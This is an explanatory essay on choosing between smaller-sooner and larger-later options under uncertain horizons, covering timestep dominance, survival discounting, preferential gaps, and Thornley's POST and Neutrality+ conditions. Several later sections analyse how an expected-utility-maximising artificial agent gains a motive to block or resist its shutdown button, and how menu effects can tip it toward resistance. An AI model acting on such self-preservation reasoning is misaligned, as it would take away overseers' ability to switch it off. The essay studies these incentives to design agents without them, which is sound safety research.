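# How to choose between smaller-sooner and larger-later options when neither dominates

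## What dominance across timesteps settles and what it leaves open

People often have to choose between a smaller benefit soon and a larger one later without knowing how long they will be able to collect. A tenant may lose the lease, or a research group may lose its funding. Decision theory, the study of how to choose given one's values and beliefs, usually handles such cases by assigning a probability to each possible end time and averaging the outcomes. Dominance reasoning can rule out an option without probability estimates if another option does at least as well whenever the end comes. It requires very few assumptions, but it often leaves more than one option to choose from.

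Time is divided into periods, and an option's utility in each period is a number that measures how well it does in that period. The option's stream is the list of these utilities. The horizon is the number of periods before the decision problem ends, and an option's total at a horizon is the sum of its utilities up to that point. Anything the option would have yielded after the end is lost.

Suppose a gardener rents a plot, and the landlord may end the lease after one year or after two. The gardener can sow a quick crop (Soon), plant bushes that bear fruit only in the second year (Late), or crowd some of each onto the plot, which suits neither very well (Split).

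| Option | Stream | Total at horizon 1 | Total at horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Late | (0, 10) | 0 | 10 |
| Split | (1, 3) | 1 | 4 |

If the lease ends after one year, Soon is best and Late gives her nothing. If it lasts two years, Late is best by a long way and Soon comes last. Split is second in both cases.

### Comparing totals at each horizon

One option timestep-dominates another if its total is at least as great at every horizon and greater at some horizon. No option in the table timestep-dominates another, so all three are non-dominated.

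The test does rank other pairs. For example, Soon dominates an option that gives (0, 3), because Soon's running totals are 3 and 3 while the other option's are 0 and 3. Comparing the two one period at a time would give no ranking, since Soon is worse in the second year. Comparing totals ranks them because a gardener who chose Soon already has her 3 when she reaches the second year. In general, moving the same utility to an earlier period never makes an option worse.

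Dominance is also transitive, and no option dominates itself, so discarding the dominated options from any finite set always leaves the gardener at least one to choose.

Economists use the same test to appraise investments. One project dominates another if its cumulative cash flow is at least as great at every date and greater at some date. Dietz and Matei (2016), in *Spaces for Agreement*, call this first-order time dominance and credit it to Bøhren and Hansen (1980) and Ekern (1981).

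With risky options, the total at a horizon has to be an expected sum, and it matters which expectation is used. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's version uses each option's expected sum given that the problem ends after one period, then given that it ends after two, and so on. Option X timestep-dominates option Y if X's conditional expectation is at least as great as Y's at every horizon and greater at some. Both options must give positive probability to the same horizons, since otherwise an option's expectation would be conditional on an event that has no chance of happening under that option.

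Thornley devised this version for artificial agents that people can shut down, with shutdown as the end of the problem. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley later called a similar condition Neutrality and used the agent's own preferences, whatever they are, to rank the options at each horizon. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments on simple agents in the same line of work.

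A coin toss illustrates the risky version. If the gardener tosses a fair coin between Soon and Late, her expected total is 1.5 at horizon 1 and 6.5 at horizon 2. Split's totals are 1 and 4, so the toss dominates Split. Whether Split is non-dominated then depends on whether the toss is one of her options and whether expected sums are the right measure. A gardener who dislikes risk might prefer a sure 4 to an even chance of 3 or 10, and the newer version of the condition uses her ranking rather than the expected sums.

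### Agreement among all horizon distributions

Why should anyone care about totals at every horizon? The best answer is a small theorem. Suppose that the gardener's choice has no effect on how long the lease lasts. Then one horizon distribution, that is, one set of probabilities for the possible horizons, applies to all her options. Write p(t) for the probability of horizon t, where t runs from 1 to some last horizon T, and write A(t) for option A's total at horizon t. The expected total of A is

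p(1)A(1) + p(2)A(2) + … + p(T)A(T).

Option A timestep-dominates option B exactly when A's expected total is at least as great as B's under every horizon distribution and greater under some.

For the proof, let D(t) = A(t) − B(t). The difference between the two expected totals is then the average of the D(t), weighted by the probabilities p(t).

Suppose first that A timestep-dominates B. Then D(t) is zero or positive at every horizon, so its weighted average is zero or positive under any distribution. D(t) is also strictly positive at some horizon, so A's expected total is strictly greater than B's under any distribution that gives that horizon a positive probability.

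Now suppose that A's expected total is at least as great as B's under every distribution and greater under some. For any horizon t, one of these distributions makes t certain. The difference in expected totals is then D(t), so D(t) cannot be negative, and A's total is at least as great as B's at every horizon. If every D(t) were zero, no distribution would put A ahead, so D(t) must be positive for some t. A therefore timestep-dominates B.

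The second half holds even without people who are certain when the end will come, which answers the objection that nobody should be certain. If A's total falls short of B's at horizon t, B still comes out ahead under a distribution that puts nearly all of its probability on t and spreads the rest over the other horizons. And for anyone who gives every horizon some chance, a dominating option is strictly better.

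The expected total has a second form, which connects it with discounting. The gardener collects the utility of period s only if the problem lasts at least s periods. Let w(s) be the probability of that, which is p(s) + p(s+1) + … + p(T), and let a(s) be the utility that A yields in period s. Adding up by periods instead of by horizons gives the same sum as before:

w(1)a(1) + w(2)a(2) + … + w(T)a(T).

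The first discount weight from a horizon distribution is 1, and later weights never rise, since nobody reaches the fifth period without passing through the fourth. Conversely, any list of non-negative weights that starts at 1 and never rises comes from exactly one horizon distribution, given by p(t) = w(t) − w(t+1), with p(T) = w(T) for the last horizon.

Timestep dominance therefore amounts to agreement among everyone who discounts with non-increasing weights: all of them rank A at least as high as B, and some rank it higher. It makes no difference to the arithmetic whether a person's weights stand for the chance of surviving to the period or for plain impatience. (With risky options the theorem holds as it stands if A(t) is the conditional expected total. The version with weights needs one assumption more, that an option's expected utility in a period does not depend on how many periods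 will follow.)

Dietz and Matei prove a richer result of this kind, in continuous time and with agreement across attitudes to risk as well as discount functions. To prove the harder direction, they likewise suppose the test fails at some date and construct a discount function that is flat up to that date and falls almost to zero after it. Someone who discounts this way ranks the two prospects in the opposite order.

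### How much disagreement remains

The gardener has only two periods, so her weights are 1 and q, where q is the probability that the lease lasts into the second year. At q = 0.2, Soon has an expected total of 3 and Late has 2. At q = 0.5, Soon has 3 and Late has 5. Reasonable people could hold either value of q, and dominance gives no reason to prefer one value over the other.

The theorem concerns pairs of options, so it does not guarantee that a non-dominated option is the best choice on some view of the horizon. Split is an example. Neither Soon nor Late dominates it, but no value of q puts it first. Its expected total, 1 + 3q, exceeds Soon's 3 only when q is above two thirds, and Late's is then above 6.

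Allowing fewer sets of discount weights can let us rank more pairs of options. Suppose that over three periods Ends yields (2, 0, 2) and Middle yields (1, 2, 1). Their running totals are (2, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 4), so neither timestep-dominates the other, and anyone sure that the problem will end after the second period prefers Middle. But if people may discount only at a constant rate, with weights 1, d and d² for some d between 0 and 1, the discounted value of Ends minus that of Middle is 1 − 2d + d², or (1 − d)². This is never negative, so everyone who discounts this way ranks Ends at least as high as Middle.

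Foster and Mitra (2003) studied this narrower kind of agreement, in which one project has the greater present value at every discount rate, and examined how the ranking changes when the rate may vary from period to period. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) treats constant-rate weights as a special case of the much larger class of positive valuations of payments at different dates. For streams without risk, agreement across every set of positive weights would require one stream to be at least as good in each period, the test that could not rank Soon above (0, 3). Timestep dominance is more demanding than agreement at every constant rate and less demanding than this period-by-period test.

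The extra rankings require an assumption about the horizon. The difference in expected total between Ends and Middle is p(1) − p(2), so ranking Ends first for certain means assuming that the problem is at least as likely to stop after one period as after two. That may well be true, but dominance was supposed to work without such assumptions. Dietz and Matei make the same kind of assumption with second-order time dominance, which admits only weights that fall by smaller and smaller steps. It helps with Ends and Middle but not with Soon and Late, because with two periods every value of q already gives a constant rate.

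A larger-later option that starts behind also can never dominate, however good its later periods are. If Late were (0, 1,000), its total at horizon 1 would still be 0 against Soon's 3. In project appraisal, Dietz and Matei note, an investment with the higher initial cost therefore cannot dominate at any order of the test unless one first rescales the projects to a common size. When they applied their combined test of time and risk to a climate policy model, they could not establish exact dominance for emissions cuts. They ranked the cuts higher by excluding what they call extreme combinations of attitudes to time and risk, but they acknowledge that research has not yet settled which attitudes are extreme.

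### When the choice changes the horizon

The theorem assumes that the choice does not affect the horizon distribution. Thornley's version of dominance does not require this, and without that assumption the link between dominance and expected totals no longer holds.

In an example of Thornley's, option A yields 1 in the first period and has a 0.1 chance of reaching the second, where it would yield 2 more. Option B yields nothing in the first period and has a 0.9 chance of reaching the second, where it would yield 2. A timestep-dominates B because its total is greater whether the problem ends after one period (1 against 0) or two (3 against 2). But B has the greater expected total, 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, against 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for A.

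Philosophers have long known about this trap. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield illustrate it with a person who hears an air-raid siren. She reasons that she will either die in the raid or survive it, and that in both cases she would rather not have spent the time in an uncomfortable shelter, so she should ignore the siren. She has forgotten that sheltering makes her less likely to die. Bales, Cohen and Handfield discuss dominance only in cases where the probabilities do not depend on the act.

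Thornley replies that the objection does not apply to the agents the principle is for. The reasoning about the siren fails because the person would much rather be alive and uncomfortable than dead and comfortable, and these agents have no such preference between outcomes with different horizons. That seems right for them, but the gardener presumably does care whether she gets a second year's harvest, so the reply does not work for someone like her. If she can pay the landlord to extend the lease, being worse off at each fixed horizon is a poor reason not to pay.

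### Why a missing ranking is not a tie

The fact that neither option dominates the other doesn't determine the gardener's attitude to them. The principle that one should prefer a dominating option applies only where there is one, so here it leaves her free to prefer Late because she trusts the landlord, or Soon because she does not. She is also free to have no preference, which can take two quite different forms.

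An agent is indifferent between two options if she lacks a preference between them and any improvement to either would give her one. She has a preferential gap if she lacks a preference and would still lack one after some improvement to one of the options. Her preferences are incomplete if she has at least one preferential gap.

If Late is improved to (0, 11), the new version dominates the old one. A gardener who goes by expected totals and puts q at exactly 0.3 was indifferent between Soon and the old Late, at 3 each, and now prefers the new Late, at 3.3. A second gardener prefers one option to another only when it dominates. She had no preference between Soon and the old Late, and she has none between Soon and the new Late, because the totals (0, 11) still do not dominate (3, 3). Her lack of preference is therefore a preferential gap. No improvement to Late's second-year payment would close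 it, but raising the first-year payment from 0 to 3 would.

Bales and colleagues give a more everyday example. Someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. If the two outings had been exactly equal in value, the picnic would now be worse and rationality would require her to go bowling. That is hard to believe of some people, and it is more natural to think that the outings were never equal for them. Orthodox decision theory counts such people as irrational because it requires complete preferences, and Bales and colleagues think the theory should change. They add that complete preferences would have to cover infinitely many outcomes, which is more than a finite mind can keep in order.

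The gardener's gap differs somewhat from the picnic-goer's, though. Bowling and picnics have different attractions, and more information might not help in comparing them. Soon and Late are measured in the same units, and the gardener can't compare them because of the horizon. A defender of expected utility can say that she just hasn't worked out how likely the second year is, and that her gap will close when she does. Someone who thinks that gaps can be reasonable even when all the probabilities are known will say that knowing this probability need not settle her choice. Much of the dispute over how to choose when neither option dominates depends on which of them is right.

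It also explains why calling a further rule for choosing among non-dominated options a "tie-breaker" can mislead. When two options are tied, nothing is at stake in the choice, so a coin flip or alphabetical order will do. A small bonus added to one of them is then enough reason to take it. As Bales and colleagues argue, a small bonus is not enough when the options were not equally good to begin with. The choice between Soon and Late makes a difference of 3 units if the lease ends early and 7 if it does not.

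A further rule is therefore needed. The gardener needs to know whether 7 more after two years is worth 3 less after one, or she needs a defensible way to choose without knowing. It can also matter whether she applies the rule to all her options or only to those that survive the dominance test. If her choice does not affect the horizon and every horizon has some chance, maximising the expected total gives the same result either way, because a dominated option never has the greatest expected total. In Thornley's example the results differ, because maximising over both options selects the one worth 1.8, which the dominance test rules out.

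The main rules on offer are these:

- Maximise expected utility with the probabilities of each horizon, including any effect that the choice has on them. Later utility then counts for less in proportion to the chance of not surviving to collect it.
- Maximise expected utility but ignore how the options change the probabilities of the horizons. This is the rule that Thornley calls Neutrality+.
- Follow a lexicographic rule: compare the options on one criterion, such as the total at horizon 1, and turn to the next criterion only if the first does not decide.
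- Satisfice, which means setting a standard, such as a total of at least 1 at every horizon, and choosing an option that meets it whether or not a better one is available.
- Leave the choice open, and pick or randomise among the options that remain. The usual companion to this is Maximality, under which one may choose any option unless one prefers some available alternative to it.

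## Maximising expected utility using the probabilities of each horizon

Under the first rule, the gardener estimates q, the probability that the lease lasts into the second year, and chooses the option with the greatest expected total. The expected total is 3 for Soon and 10q for Late, so Late beats Soon if q is above 0.3. As before, Split never comes first.

She can get the same threshold by comparing what she stands to gain or lose. Soon is better by 3 if the lease ends after one year, and Late is better by 7 if it lasts for two. Late is the better choice when 7q is greater than 3(1 − q), or when q is above 0.3. So it can make sense to plant the bushes even if she thinks the lease will probably end early. If Late yielded only 4 in its second year, it would be better by just 1, and she would need a q above 0.75. If it yielded 1,000, a q above 0.003 would be enough. A gardener who planned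 only for the most likely horizon would make the same choice in all three cases.

### The axioms behind the rule

An old argument for averaging is that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run. This gives little reason to average to someone who rents one plot once, and such arguments have lost some popularity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The more usual defence starts from conditions on preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four such conditions for preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Soon and Late are both lotteries once q has a value.

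- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with some third lottery is at least as good as a mixture of B with that lottery in the same proportions.

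If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the greater expected utility. Only the function's zero point and its unit are arbitrary.

The argument relies heavily on independence. Suppose a flood may ruin the plot before any harvest, with the same probability whatever she plants. If she would choose Late without the risk of flood, independence requires her to choose it with the risk too, because a flood would leave her with nothing in either case. Continuity implies that some chance of a total of 10, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good to her as a sure 3. If the totals measure utility, that chance is 0.3.

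The theorem does not imply that they do. A gardener who prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 3 or 10 can satisfy every axiom if her utility rises more and more slowly as the total grows. If her utility is the square root of the total, for example, Late beats Soon only when q is above about 0.55. If anything beyond 4 is worthless to her, Split is the best choice for every q between two thirds and 1. So the claim that Split is never the best choice depends on adding up utilities over the periods and caring only about the average of the sums. The calculations below assume this unless otherwise noted.

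Completeness is the axiom most relevant to the dispute over preferential gaps, because it rules them out, but one can doubt whether anyone needs to obey it. Manski (2008) points out in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* that the axioms require consistency across many choices that an agent will never face. A farmer choosing what to plant wants a good harvest from the crops available, and doesn't care about consistency across hypothetical choices. Manski concludes that any choice that respects dominance is rational, and that maximising expected utility is one acceptable rule among several.

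His argument shows that the gardener may reject the rule, but it gives her no reason to. The rule takes account of both how likely each horizon is and how much depends on it, whether or not one accepts the axioms.

### Discounting as the chance of surviving

Economists have long used this rule for people who do not know how long they will live. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, weighted the utility of future consumption by the probability of being alive to enjoy it. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* uses a model in which these survival probabilities are the only source of discounting.

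Suppose the landlord renews the lease each year with the same known probability s. The weights on successive years are then 1, s, s² and so on. Each year counts for a fixed fraction of the year before, which is exponential discounting. In continuous time, if the hazard rate (the chance of ending per unit of time) is a constant λ, a reward after a delay t has weight e^(−λt). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that a lender facing a constant risk of default can use the same formula to set an interest rate.

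*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) turns this into a rule that one should wait to collect a growing reward as long as its percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate. If a stand of timber starts with no value and gains the same amount every year, its percentage growth rate after t years is 1/t. With a hazard of 5% a year, the owner should cut after 20 years.

Things change if the gardener does not know the hazard. Suppose she thinks two kinds of landlord are equally likely, one who renews with probability 0.9 each year and one who renews with probability 0.5.

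| Year | Chance of reaching it | Chance of reaching it from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

The yearly risk falls from 30% to about 19% even though neither landlord changes, because a tenant who is still there in the third year probably has the patient landlord.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this effect to explain why people in experiments seem to discount long delays at a lower rate than short ones. If someone's beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average survival probability after a delay t is 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic curve psychologists often fit to their data. Other beliefs give different curves, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that exponential discounting corresponds to complete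 certainty about the hazard.

Falling discount rates need not make people abandon their plans here, though they are often said to have that effect. Suppose the gardener can have 10 in year 3 or 13 in year 4, if she still has the plot. Today these are worth 5.3 and about 5.55, so she plans to wait for the 13. If she reaches year 3 and updates her beliefs about the landlord, she puts the chance of another renewal at about 0.81. The 13 is then worth about 10.5, so she still prefers to wait. If she ignored what she had learned from the renewals and went back to her original 0.7, the 13 would be worth only 9.1, and she would take the 10.

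Let w(t) be the original probability of reaching period t. For someone who has reached period k, the probability of reaching a later period t is w(t)/w(k). Updating therefore divides the probability of every remaining period by w(k), which cannot change the order of the remaining options. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the update for a hazard with a gamma distribution, a flexible family that includes the exponential. If the distribution starts with parameters α and β, surviving for a time t changes β to β + t, and the expected hazard falls to α/(β + t).

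Mortality risk is unlikely to explain all the impatience that experimenters observe. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in people and animals. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) describes another explanation, in which Dasgupta and Maskin kept the hazard constant and derived hyperbolic discounting from the possibility that a payment arrives early. The gardener should still count whatever risks she actually faces.

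### Spending or investing over many periods

In one of Thornley's examples, Spend yields (1, 0, 0, …) and Invest yields (0, 10, 10, …). Spend is ahead at horizon 1 and Invest is ahead at every later horizon, so neither dominates the other.

Let s be the constant probability of surviving from one period to the next. Spend has an expected total of 1. Invest has an expected total of

10(s + s² + s³ + …) = 10s/(1 − s).

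This is greater than 1 when 10s is greater than 1 − s, so Invest wins if s exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09.

If there were only two periods, the threshold would be 0.1. Adding all the later payments lowers it by less than 0.01, because an agent that unlikely to survive will rarely collect them. They matter far more when survival is likely. At s = 0.99, the second-period payment is worth 9.9 and the whole stream is worth 990.

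### Rates of reward when the choice repeats

The comparison so far assumes that the agent chooses only once. Suppose a worker can earn 3 from a one-day job or 10 from a four-day job, with payment at the end. If she can do only one of them and will certainly be paid, the longer job is better. But if another job is always available, she should compare earnings over the same period. In four days she can earn 12 from one-day jobs, so they are better than the four-day job.

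In this case she does not need probabilities. The running totals from the short jobs are 3, 6, 9 and 12, against 0, 0, 0 and 10 from the long one, and the short jobs stay ahead however many times the pattern repeats. Once the streams include what she could do with the time she saved, the short jobs dominate, so she does not face a trade-off between smaller-sooner and larger-later.

If the long job paid 13, it would have the higher rate, at 3.25 a day. Neither stream would then dominate, and the risk of losing the work would matter. If the work continues from each day to the next with constant probability s, a long job has an expected value of 13s³ and four short jobs have an expected value of 3(1 + s + s² + s³). The long job is better only if s is above about 0.95. A higher average rate is therefore enough to decide the choice only when the work is very likely to continue.

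Time between jobs matters too. If the worker has to wait a day before starting each job, the short job brings in 3 every two days and the long one brings in 10 every five. Over ten days that makes 15 against 20, so the long job is now better. Her choice changes only because each job now takes up a different amount of her time. In general, a reward R that takes t days, with D further days between rewards, comes at a rate of R/(D + t), which falls hyperbolically as t grows. *Microfoundations of Discounting* notes that biologists and psychologists have long known that maximising a rate can produce hyperbolic discounting and reversals of preference.

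### When the choice changes how long things last

The rule differs most from dominance when an option affects the horizon. In Thornley's earlier example, option A represents an artificial agent leaving its shutdown button alone (Leave), and option B represents the agent blocking it (Block).

| Option | Total at horizon 1 | Total at horizon 2 | Probability of horizon 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
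| Leave | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Blocking the button lowers utility by 1 at either horizon, which is why Leave dominates. But blocking also raises the chance of a second period from 0.1 to 0.9. The second period is worth 2, so this adds 1.6 to expected utility, for a net gain of 0.6. With Leave's chance fixed at 0.1, blocking has the higher expected utility whenever it raises the chance of a second period above 0.6.

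This reasoning is sound for a gardener who can pay to extend her lease. But it also gives an artificial agent a motive to resist being switched off, and Thornley wanted to design agents without that motive.

### Removing dominated options first

In 2024 Thornley suggested a rule that might make such agents useful and seems to combine the advantages of both approaches. The agent first removes every option that another option timestep-dominates, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected total. Given Leave and Block, it leaves the button alone. Given Spend and Invest, it removes neither, and invests if its chance of survival is high enough.

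A third option causes difficulties. Neither this option nor the calculation that follows is Thornley's. Let Cash yield 1.5 in the first period and nothing afterwards, so that its totals are 1.5 at both horizons and its expected total is 1.5 whatever their probabilities. (Both horizons have some chance under all three options.) Taking the options in pairs, the rule gives these results:

- Leave beats Block, because it dominates Block.
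- Block beats Cash, because neither dominates the other and 1.8 is greater than 1.5.
- Cash beats Leave, because neither dominates the other and 1.5 is greater than 1.2.

The agent's choices are cyclic, and they depend on an option it does not take. When offered only Block and Cash, it chooses Block. When Leave is also available, it rules out Block and compares Cash with Leave, so it chooses Cash.

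Any immediate payment between 1.2 and 1.8 produces the same cycle as 1.5. This happens because the agent ignores its effect on the horizon when it removes options but counts that effect when it chooses among the rest. The cycle cannot arise when the choice does not affect the horizon.

The problem can also arise without an option invented to produce it. Thornley later discusses an agent for which surviving an attempt to resist shutdown would be evidence that it is powerful, and so that it will be more successful later. Leaving the button alone again has totals of 1 and 3, with a 0.1 chance of reaching the second period. Resisting with many resources has totals of 0 and 10, with a 0.9 chance of reaching it. Resisting with few resources has totals of 0 and 11, with a 0.1001 chance.

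Thornley uses these figures for a different purpose, but one can apply the earlier rule to them. The expected total is 1.2 for leaving the button alone, 9 for resisting with many resources, and about 1.1 for resisting with few. Resisting with few resources dominates resisting with many, despite its lower expected total. The agent therefore leaves the button alone when all three options are available, but resists with many resources when it can't resist with few. Whether it resists shutdown thus depends on whether it has an option that it would not choose.

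### Ways out of the cycle

One response is to drop the dominance principle and maximise the expected total over the whole menu. This gives the order Block, Cash, Leave, with no cycle. It suits the gardener, but it does not help someone designing an agent that will not spend resources to avoid shutdown.

A second response is to keep the rule but deny that it expresses preferences between pairs of options. The rule takes a menu and returns a choice, and the agent only ever faces one menu at a time. Manski's position gives this some support. He holds that transitivity is compelling when dominance orders the options and optional otherwise, and gives an example where violating it looks sensible.

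A farmer has three fields. He can plant corn or soy in the first, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. Corn earns 2 per field in one kind of year and loses 1 in the other, and soy does the reverse. If he plants corn in the first field, soy in the second and nothing in the third, he earns 1 in either kind of year. If we read these choices as preferences, he prefers corn to soy, soy to nothing and nothing to corn. But every plan that fits transitive preferences earns nothing or makes a loss in one kind of year.

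The farmer has a good reason for his cycle, since he adds up the three fields and his choices insure one another. An agent choosing once among Leave, Block and Cash has no such reason. Manski's conditions do not justify removing Block either. Besides ordinary dominance, he asks agents with known probabilities to respect stochastic dominance, under which one option dominates another only if, for every possible total, it is at least as likely to exceed that total. Leave is more likely than Block to yield more than 0, but Block is more likely to yield more than 1, so neither stochastically dominates the other.

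Still, a designer might accept some odd behaviour across menus if the dangerous menus were rare. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals, so an option like Leave is nearly always available. If so, the agent will seldom face Block and Cash alone. That helps with safety, but the agent's choices are still hard to predict from its choices on smaller menus. The statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Manski quotes, thought it a serious fault in a rule if an option rejected from a small menu could become acceptable when the menu grows. Cash becomes acceptable in this way when Leave is added. A further question is whether anyone could exploit the cycle through a series of trades, known as a money pump.

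The third response is to change the second step. Suppose that the agent scores options so that a dominating option always scores higher than the one it dominates. Choosing the highest-scoring option then never selects a dominated one, so the removal step becomes unnecessary. Cycles are also impossible, because numerical scores put the options in a consistent order. The ordinary expected total fails this condition when options change the horizon. Neutrality+, Thornley's later rule, meets it by ignoring those changes.

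### Tiny chances of very long horizons

Another objection applies even when the choice does not affect the horizon. If later totals are large enough, horizons that almost certainly will not occur can determine which option has the higher expected utility.

Suppose a plot yields 2 in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, 8 in the fourth and so on, so that its total doubles every year. The lease has an even chance of ending each year and must end after year 100. The expected total is 101, so the rule is to choose this plot over one that yields a sure 100 in the first year. Yet the doubling plot yields more than 100 only if the lease reaches year 7, a 1 in 64 chance. Just over half of the expected total comes from leases of more than 50 years, which have a combined probability of less than one in a thousand trillion.

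Without the limit of 100 years, the expected total would be infinite, and the example would have the same structure as the St Petersburg game. In that game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that diminishing returns to money can make the game's value finite, but that the problem comes back if the prizes are in units of utility.

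Waiting for a growing reward can have a similar effect. If a reward grows by 10% a year and the yearly risk of losing it is 5%, then under Tannira and Bettencourt's rule one should keep waiting forever, and so never collect it. A plan to collect it after 100 years has an expected value of about 82 times the original reward, though the chance of collecting anything is about 0.6%.

The objection is much weaker when yields are steady and the hazard is known. If Invest has a survival probability of 0.5, everything after the tenth period contributes about 0.2% of its expected total. Long horizons make up most of the expected total when yields grow at least as fast as the chance of survival falls. Uncertainty about the hazard can also give them more weight. Under Sozou's hyperbolic curve, even a constant yield has an infinite expected total over an endless future, because the agent assigns some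 probability to hazards very close to zero.

One reply is to put an upper limit on utility, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms permit. A one-in-a-million chance can then add at most a millionth of the utility scale's range to expected utility. But a limit also requires great caution near the top of the scale. If utility runs from 0 to 1,000, a gardener with a sure 999 should refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-a-thousand risk of leaving her at 0, however many good years it might bring.

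The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal to treat very small probabilities as zero. The result depends on which probabilities are ignored. If the landlord renews with probability 0.999 each year, no single horizon has a probability above 0.001, so a gardener who ignored every horizon less likely than 1 in 500 would ignore them all. It is better for her to apply the threshold to the chance of reaching each year. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, she would count the first ten years of the doubling plot and value the plot at 11.

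This version treats two options as equal if they differ only after the cut-off, even if one dominates the other. Manski advises applying rules with this kind of defect only to undominated options. That is safe here as long as the choice does not affect the horizon. A dominated option never has a higher shortened total than the option that dominates it, so removing dominated options first cannot produce a cycle like the one with Leave, Block and Cash. The threshold is still arbitrary, and a gardener who sets it at 1 in 50 would value the same plot at 7.

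## Maximising expected utility while ignoring effects on the horizon

Neutrality+, Thornley's later rule, scores each option by adding up its totals at the possible horizons or, if the option is risky, its expected totals conditional on each horizon. The rule does not weight the horizons by their probabilities, so an agent that follows it gains nothing by making a later end more likely.

For Leave, Cash and Block the scores are as follows.

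| Option | Total at horizon 1 | Total at horizon 2 | Sum | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Cash | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

The sums put the options in the opposite order from their expected totals, and the cycle is gone.

Thornley derives this way of adding up totals from a short list of conditions on preferences. Designers would have to train some of these conditions into an artificial agent, and Thornley expects any competent agent to satisfy the rest.

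### No preference between different horizons

This approach starts from a condition that Thornley calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many outcomes that share a horizon, but none between outcomes with different horizons. Here, preferring one option to another means reliably choosing it, and lacking a preference means sometimes choosing one and sometimes the other.

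Such an agent may prefer 3 to 2 when both outcomes end after one period. But it has no preference between 2 after one period and 1,000 after two, and no improvement to either option would create a preference. The person choosing between bowling and a picnic is less extreme, since she would go bowling if the tram fare were high enough.

In practice, options are usually lotteries over several horizons. Thornley argues that a POST-agent has preferences only between lotteries that could result in exactly the same set of horizons. If two lotteries have no horizon in common, the lack of preference follows from Negative Dominance, which says that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. A POST-agent has no preference between outcomes with different horizons, so no such pair exists.

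Lotteries that share only some of their horizons need a longer argument. In the table below, three states of the world are equally likely, and each entry gives a total and the horizon at which it comes.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 at horizon 1 | 3 at horizon 1 | 3 at horizon 1 |
| B | 2 at horizon 1 | 2 at horizon 1 | 5 at horizon 2 |
| C | 1 at horizon 1 | 4 at horizon 2 | 4 at horizon 2 |
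| D | 3 at horizon 2 | 3 at horizon 2 | 3 at horizon 2 |
| E | 5 at horizon 1 | 2 at horizon 2 | 2 at horizon 2 |
| F | 4 at horizon 1 | 4 at horizon 1 | 1 at horizon 2 |

An agent would have circular preferences here if it followed the seemingly natural rule of preferring any option that is better in two states and never worse. A is better than B in states 1 and 2, and the agent has no preference between their outcomes in state 3. B is also better than C in two states and never worse, and the same is true of C and D, D and E, E and F, and F and A.

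Thornley assumes that a competent agent's preferences never form a circle. Thornley also assumes that if the agent had any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries, it would have them in the clearest cases, where one lottery is very probably better and certainly not worse. Together these assumptions imply that the agent has no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. Tables with more states produce the same circle for any probability of being better short of 1, so the argument still holds if a two-thirds chance is not clear enough.

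This leaves the agent with preferences over a rather narrow range of lotteries. Thornley replies that the range covers every choice a competent agent will face, because such an agent gives each horizon a nonzero probability whatever it does. If an agent gave some horizon zero probability conditional on an act, and then performed that act, no later evidence could raise the probability, and the agent would be willing to bet everything it had against that horizon in return for nothing.

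On this reply, whether the agent can compare two options can depend on the difference between a tiny chance and none. The agent can compare an option that will probably last a second period with one that has a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting that long, but if that chance falls to zero, the agent has no preference between them, whatever their totals.

### Refusing to pay for a shift in probability

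The next condition is about paying to make some outcomes more likely than others. In Thornley's example, an ice-cream shop gives away a free ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. A customer has no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel. The server offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of her choice for a dollar. Thornley thinks that she should refuse, whether she is indifferent between the flavours or has preferential gaps between them. It would be strange for her to pay for a biased spin if she would happily spin the wheel even when she could pick a flavour herself.

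Suppose lottery X leads to X₁, X₂ and so on, each with some probability, and the agent has no preference between any of these. Lottery Y leads to Y₁, Y₂ and so on, with different probabilities. If the agent finds each Xᵢ at least as good as the corresponding Yᵢ, and prefers at least one Xᵢ to its Yᵢ, it prefers lottery X to lottery Y.

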